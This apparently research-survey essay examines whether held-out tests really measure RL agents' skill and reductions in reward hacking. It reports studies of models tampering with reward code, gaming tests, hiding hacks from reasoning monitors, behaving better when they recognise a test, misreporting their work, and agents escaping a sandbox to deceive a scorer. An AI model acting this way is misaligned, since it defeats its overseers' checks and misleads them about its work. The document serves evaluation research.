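The research team wrote all 400 environments in *RLVE* by hand, so the training and test sets can't share the biases of a generating model. But the same people wrote both sets, and they often wrote several versions of one idea. Besides the Skyscraper and Countdown pairs, the environments' names suggest many other similarities between the sets. For example, the 256 training environments include sorting with one stack, and the 50 held-out ones include sorting with two. Training also covers counting minimum spanning trees and matching two whole graphs, while the test covers finding a minimum spanning tree and matching part of a graph to another graph. Three of the held-out environments also appear to be variants of one problem about sums over divisors, which would leave the test with fewer than 50 independent problems.

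The verifiers also share conventions. In all six that the paper describes in detail, an answer that the verifier can't parse gets the lowest possible reward, −1. A model that learns to format its answers properly will therefore do better throughout the suite. Formatting is a useful skill, but learning it could raise held-out scores without any improvement in reasoning.

Liu and colleagues gave a better idea of how far the benefits reach when they trained three larger models on RLVE's environments as a comparison for SPADE. They tested the models on eight benchmarks from other groups. Four are categories of Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles with program verifiers, much like RLVE's. The other four cover competition mathematics, science and coding. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models gained an average of about 5 points on the puzzles and 2 on the rest. The 30-billion-parameter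 model gained an average of 8.0 points on the puzzles but lost an average of 2.4 on the rest, and its score on one year's mathematics competition fell by 4.6.

Different people wrote Reasoning Gym and the training environments, so shared authorship can't explain these gains. The larger gains on Reasoning Gym suggest that transfer depends partly on how closely a test resembles training. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with SPADE's tool-use environments, where the 30-billion-parameter model gained 13.9 points on the benchmark whose tasks were most like the generated ones and 3.6 on the least similar of the three. They didn't show the generator any test material, but they wrote its instructions to target the type of task in these benchmarks, which makes the benchmarks less independent.

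### The same flaws on both sides

To audit the first version of TMax, Ivison and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, label each of the 14,601 tasks. It classified 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce the correct solution and 10.9% as leaking the answer, for example by including it or the tests in the agent's starting files. In another 3.0%, the instructions contradicted the checks. Only 7.7% had no detected problem.

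These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Yao, Pang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to audit nearly the same collection for the RIVER recipe and found weak verifiers in only about 40% of tasks. Both audits found defects in most tasks, but neither measured how often agents exploited them.

A simple model shows what would happen if they did. Let $s$ be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, $w$ the share with weak checks, and $h$ the chance that the agent gets past a weak check on a task it hasn't solved. If weak checks are equally common among solved and unsolved tasks, its score is

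$$s + (1-s)\,w\,h$$

Suppose an agent solves 30% of tasks before training ($s = 0.3$) and never games a check ($h = 0$). Training raises $s$ to 0.35 and $h$ to 0.5. With $w = 0.764$, the score rises to $0.35 + 0.65 \times 0.764 \times 0.5 \approx 0.60$. The agent's success rate appears to have doubled, but the share of tasks it solves has risen by only 5 percentage points.

A random split gives the held-out tasks about the same share of weak checks as the training tasks, so the agent gets this inflated score of 60% on the same-source test. Leaked answers inflate the score in the same way. An agent that starts every task by searching for leftover test files will sometimes earn a reward for it, both in training and on the held-out tasks. On a benchmark without leaks or weak checks, the search would use up a few turns without finding anything, and the agent would score 35%.

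Ivison and colleagues then had GPT 5.6 Sol repair the tasks. They kept 12,440 repaired tasks and the 1,125 clean ones, and dropped the other 1,036. The repairs improved Qwen3.5-9B's results on Terminal-Bench Lite. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the model gained 9.1 points from training, up from 6.8 before the repairs, but that difference is small enough to be chance. So the agent learned less with weak checks, but it still learned a lot.

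The team thinks the repairs helped by making the agent less likely to rely on shortcuts, but the results don't show how much the flaws would have inflated a same-source score. They could measure this with the material they already have by having an agent trained on the original tasks attempt a held-out set once, then grading the results with both the old and the repaired checks. The difference between the two scores would show how much credit the old checks gave for incomplete work. The team didn't repeat the full audit after the repairs, so the repaired checks may still have flaws.

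### When models learned the annotator

Researchers found a similar problem in earlier language datasets, where the shared source was the people who wrote the examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) used supervised fine-tuning to train BERT, an early language model, on three datasets written by paid workers. In two of them, a few workers had written most of the examples. One worker wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of 5,457 science questions.

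BERT could often predict which worker had written a question. It also answered more accurately when its input included the worker's identity. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. Geva and colleagues then held out all the questions by certain workers. In five such tests on OpenBookQA, each with five held-out workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than with a random split of the same size. On the other two datasets, accuracy was lower in only about half of the tests.

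To check whether scores were lower only because the held-out workers wrote harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one worker's questions into the training set, while keeping its total size the same. If the questions were just hard, a few examples shouldn't have helped much. But accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose quickly in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, by 10 to 20 points. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples from 380 workers. They suggest that MNLI's size and more even spread of examples across workers made the model less dependent on individual writers.

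The same check would help explain the gap between Endless Terminals and Terminal-Bench. A developer could replace a few training tasks with Terminal-Bench tasks and test on the remaining Terminal-Bench tasks. A sharp rise in the score would suggest that the gap came from unfamiliar authorship, while little change would suggest that it came from difficulty. The check would work only if the agent sometimes succeeded at the added tasks, since an agent learns nothing through reinforcement learning from tasks it always fails.

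Another option is to compare two pipelines, A and B, by training one agent on each and testing both agents on held-out tasks from each. If $S_{AB}$ is the score of the agent trained on A and tested on B, the average advantage of training on the test's own source is

$$\frac{(S_{AA} - S_{BA}) + (S_{BB} - S_{AB})}{2}$$

Suppose A's tasks are easy and B's are hard. On A's tasks, the agent trained on A scores 60% and the agent trained on B scores 50%. On B's tasks, the agent trained on B scores 12% and the agent trained on A scores 8%. The agent trained on A scores 52 points lower on B's tasks than on A's, but the average advantage of training on the same source as the test is only 7 points (10 on A's tasks and 4 on B's). Comparing the two agents on the same tasks avoids mistaking a harder test for a loss of skill, and averaging the two differences cancels out any general superiority of one training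 set.

### Companies that supply both training and tests

A lab's training and test environments can share a source even if the lab made neither. Barber and Denain list Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing among the data companies that now sell environments. AI labs use these for both training and benchmarking, although an employee at one startup said that requests for training are 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Suppliers may sell the same environments to several labs, since exclusive rights cost roughly four to five times as much. A lab could therefore train a model on one company's environments and then report the model's score on a benchmark from the same company.

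Surge built Corecraft to train and evaluate leading models, and uses it to rank them. If some of those models trained on other Surge environments, the ranking would be partly a same-source test for them but an independent test for their competitors. Outsiders can't easily check whether any did. Barber and Denain found that even the companies selling environments often don't know how buyers use them.

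Some suppliers present reuse as an advantage. One of the main points of *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Sequoia Capital's interview with the company Prime Intellect, is that the same environment can be used for both evaluation and training. Prime Intellect has also offered bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. An agent trained in one of these could learn a benchmark's format and typical tasks without seeing any of its questions. Neither the interview nor Barber and Denain's article documents a case where sharing a supplier inflated a score, so the evidence so far shows only that this could happen.

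Training tasks that share authors with a benchmark don't always give a visible advantage on it. About 20 people are listed as authors on both Terminal-Bench and OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that also created Terminal-Bench Lite. When Ivison and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on OpenThoughts-Agent's reinforcement learning tasks, it scored 59.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite and 22.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Training on Endless Terminals, which came from a different team, gave higher scores of 62.0% and 28.4%.

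## Whether reductions in reward hacking carry over to new environments

Solving an unfamiliar task is direct evidence of an agent's skill. It is harder to show that an agent has stopped reward hacking, because an agent can fail to cheat for many reasons. Suppose a developer notices that its customer-service agent issues returns without asking customers to confirm them. The developer adds a check for the confirmation and retrains the agent, and unconfirmed returns on held-out tasks fall from 40% to 2%. If those tasks offered no other way to cheat, the low rate shows only that the agent now asks for confirmation.

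For a low rate to mean more than that, the test has to contain a shortcut that works, the shortcut has to differ from those penalized in training, and the measurement has to detect it. Suppose a share $w$ of the test tasks contains a working shortcut, the agent takes such a shortcut with probability $h$, and the detector notices with probability $d$. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate is

$$w\,h\,d$$

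With $w = 0.8$, $h = 0.5$ and $d = 0.9$, the rate is 36%. Halving any of the three lowers it to 18%, but only a fall in $h$ means the agent cheats less when it can.

The share of working shortcuts is often uncertain. The dataset in *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* has 8,993 tasks written by a model, and human reviewers found that 88% of the scenarios meant to be hackable reliably worked as intended. A developer can also lower the share on purpose. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a suite of multi-step tool tasks, making the environments harder to exploit cut the exploit rate of the same models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%. Closing loopholes is a good way to make an agent safer to use, but if a developer closes them between testing one model and the next, the drop is weak evidence about the newer model.

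### What a lower rate can mean

Even when $h$ really does fall, there are three explanations. The agent may have dropped the proxy behavior and now tries to do what the customer wants. It may have learned to avoid only the shortcuts that training penalized. Or it may behave well only where the setting resembles the one in which it was penalized. Different tests can tell these agents apart:

| What the agent learned | Old shortcut, familiar setting | New shortcut, familiar setting | Old shortcut, new setting |
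|---|---|---|---|
| To serve the customer | Rarely cheats | Rarely cheats | Rarely cheats |
| To avoid the penalized shortcuts | Rarely cheats | Cheats | Rarely cheats |
| To behave well in familiar settings | Rarely cheats | Rarely cheats | Cheats |

A random split of one pipeline's environments tests agents only on known shortcuts in familiar settings, where all three agents get the same score. Real agents may combine these patterns, for example by avoiding a few known shortcuts everywhere and others only in familiar settings.

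### Shortcuts that training didn't penalize

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, ran an early test with a held-out environment. They trained language models in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, starting with telling users what they wanted to hear. In the held-out environment, a model could rewrite the code that computed its reward. Models trained on the whole series occasionally did this, although they had never been trained to. Retraining them not to game the earlier environments made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. A developer that tested only the earlier environments would have missed the remaining tampering.

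Reward hacking may also carry over to new environments more easily than the methods for detecting it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model trained to exploit rewards in one of three areas: flattering users, writing needlessly long answers, and gaming code tests. Training it only to game code tests raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it only to flatter users raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

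The team also trained an auditor to detect hacks in one area and tested it in the others. They scored it by how often it ranked a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest answer, where 50% is guessing. It scored 75% to 77% when transferring between flattery and long answers, but only 55% to 62% when one of the two areas was code gaming. Efforts to reduce hacking also transferred better between flattery and long answers than to or from code gaming. Training against all three kinds of hack at once worked nearly as well as training against each separately, so a developer can cover several known kinds in one training run. However, the weak transfer to and from code gaming is a reason to doubt that such a run would also reduce a fourth kind it didn't include.

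Some agents rarely cheat because they don't look for ways to do it. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the nonprofit research group EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 kinds that weren't in the training data. When the prompt told the models to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Because the researchers had trained these models to cheat, the experiment doesn't test a remedy, but it shows that models with similar ability to find new exploits can differ greatly in how often they use them, and that one line in a prompt can greatly change that rate. Developers could separate a model's ability to cheat from its inclination to do so by testing it with and without such a line.

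Studies of remedies for reward hacking don't always test new shortcuts. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tests a method that weakens the learning signal from attempts that look like hacks. The team trained models on LeetCode programming problems with write access that made cheating possible, then measured cheating on LeetCode test problems with the same access. It also tested coding skill on two outside benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. The hacking results therefore cover new problems but no new ways to cheat. This is a fair way to compare remedies, but it can't distinguish a model that stopped pursuing the proxy from one that learned to avoid a particular hack.

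*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) comes closer. Efroni planted shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, because the usual detectors, human inspection and language-model judges, can be unreliable. Efroni then varied how much information about the shortcut the prompt included, to test whether a warning also prevents exploits it doesn't cover. This tests prompts, but a developer could use the same tasks to test training by penalizing some of the planted shortcuts and measuring how often the agent uses the others.

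### Settings that don't resemble training

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) provides evidence that good behavior can depend on the setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to reward hack and became misaligned in broader ways, such as attempting sabotage. After standard safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks.

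Here the test that resembled the safety training was misleading. The result concerns misalignment in general more than the rate of reward hacking, but the same could happen with a customer-service agent. If a developer penalizes dishonesty only in short conversations, a test of short conversations can't show how the agent behaves after 20 tool calls. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that more diverse safety training was an effective remedy, which supports varying the setting as well as the shortcut.

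In a much smaller experiment, whether models cheated depended on one sentence in the prompt. *Countdown-Code* (2026) asks a model to combine given numbers into an expression, but the model can also cheat by changing the file that checks the answer. The training prompts included a sentence telling the model that the test would pass perfectly if it did the task without errors, and this sentence was removed for testing. Two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time with the sentence and almost never without it.

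The team did this deliberately, using a technique called inoculation prompting, which ties an unwanted behavior to an instruction that won't appear in use. It concludes that the behavior depends on the prompt and isn't deeply internalized. That helps if the instruction never reappears, but the model still cheats almost every time it sees it, so a developer also has to find out whether similar wording from a user would trigger the cheating. On a test without the instruction, this model would score nearly the same as a model that had never learned to cheat.

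The setting can also affect an agent's behavior by revealing that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two Anthropic models cheated in a honeypot, an environment built to tempt an agent into taking a shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark that measures agent behavior.

| Prompt | Claude Fable 5.1 cheated (%) | Claude Fable 5.2 cheated (%) |
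|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 34 |
| With the line about a benchmark | 53 | 7 |

The added line hardly affected Fable 5.1's rate of cheating but cut Fable 5.2's by about four-fifths. It therefore makes the improvement between the two models look larger. Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less often than Fable 5.1 with the original prompt and 87% less often with the added line. A developer whose tests are easy to recognize could report the 87% reduction while users experience something closer to 40%.

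This comes from one environment and one added line, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The same post also reports that, on a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 still exploited scoring flaws in an ordinary programming task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that wasn't designed as a trap. It did much of its work outside the part of the program being measured and tuned its solution to the test data. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved only on more recognizable shortcuts.

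### When the penalty and the measurement use the same signal

Developers often look for reward hacking by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This works less well if training penalizes what the model writes there. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, outside any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

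If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of hacks, these figures give a rough estimate of how it changed. At the start, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 hacks. By the end, there were 126 hacks for every 100 at the start, and it mentioned about 80 of them. Unmentioned hacks therefore quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The use of such wording fell much more, perhaps because the model used fewer of these words even when it still mentioned a hack.

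A developer that monitored only the wording would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. In the formula, training lowered $d$ and left $h$ the same or higher. A comparison run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning supports this explanation, because the amount of hack-related wording stayed roughly constant. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite this example as a reason Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

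The same problem can arise with any signal that training and testing share. If a language-model judge penalizes suspicious code in training and then checks for hacking in the test, an agent that learned to write code the judge doesn't flag will appear to have stopped hacking, even if it hasn't. This is similar to the problem of weak verifiers in generated tasks, except that the flaw is in the hack detector.

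Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it will reveal a hack. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, found that models often misrepresent their work with no sign in their reasoning that they planned to. Typically, the model just writes that it will now summarize what it has done. A model's own report can also mislead people. peralice at first thought that the graders had wrongly accused Fable 5.2, but a closer look showed that the model had described its solutions as using different numbers from the ones in its code.

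One safeguard is to use several detectors that rely on different evidence. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses programming environments where an agent can easily write the expected answers into its code or edit the test files. It compares three ways of detecting these hacks with human review, using tests hidden from the agent, a language-model judge and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. But these environments are for testing, and a judge that works well on models in general may work less well on a model trained against it.

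### How developers and outside testers build the tests

Tests of reward hacking in current models differ in who wrote them and in how natural the shortcuts are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology advises evaluators to think about loopholes partly because models may have learned hacking strategies in training. Evaluators could detect such a strategy by testing a model on the same loopholes it met in training, then use different loopholes to see whether the strategy carries over.

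One set of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview consists of impossible coding problems, so an agent that passes must have cheated. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the model's system card, reports that the model hacked 37.5% of the time with no special prompt and 20.0% when prompted not to, lower rates than for any previous model. The summary describes the tests as separate from the training environments.

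Even so, these may be same-source tests, which share the training environments' harness and assumptions about how agents cheat. The impossible problems also measure what an agent does when it cannot succeed honestly. An agent may behave differently when it could finish a task honestly but cheating is faster, which is probably more common in real work.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* uses shortcuts of that more natural kind, such as skipping a step meant to verify the agent's work, inferring an answer from nearby metadata, or tampering with a function that evaluates the agent. Across 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the rate of these exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The benchmark can also link tasks into chains, as a stand-in for longer jobs. Models rarely cheated in chains of one or two steps, but the rate rose sharply at five.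 A developer whose held-out tasks are all short could therefore report a low rate for an agent that cheats often in longer work.

The clearest test from an independent source is in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, has its own researchers write the tasks and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data. The reward hacking test averages results over 25 scenarios and covers 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The shortcuts include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared storage area deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Learning only not to edit test files would not help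 an agent in this scenario.

Neither the tracker's main page nor Faisal's article names the harness, so it is unclear how closely the setup resembles what each developer uses in training. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. If a developer trains a model on problems found in those evaluations, the public test becomes less independent for that model, even if the tasks never leak.

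With only 25 scenarios, the test can miss infrequent cheating. If results within an environment have a correlation of 0.5, the 25 scenarios provide about as much information as 15 independent ones. An agent that cheats in 5% of such scenarios would then have about a 46% chance of completing the test without cheating. The published uncertainty is also large. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

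Fable 5.2 also scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's test, so the two models tied there despite differing by 20 points on peralice's honeypots. The ranges are wide enough that chance may explain part of this discrepancy. The honeypots may also contain more of the shortcuts that Fable 5.2 recognizes. Neither a single rate nor a comparison of rates from tests with different shortcuts is enough to tell which model cheats less in general.

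All of these tests depend on shortcuts that their designers thought of or noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the scorer. A test designer is unlikely to have planted that shortcut. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
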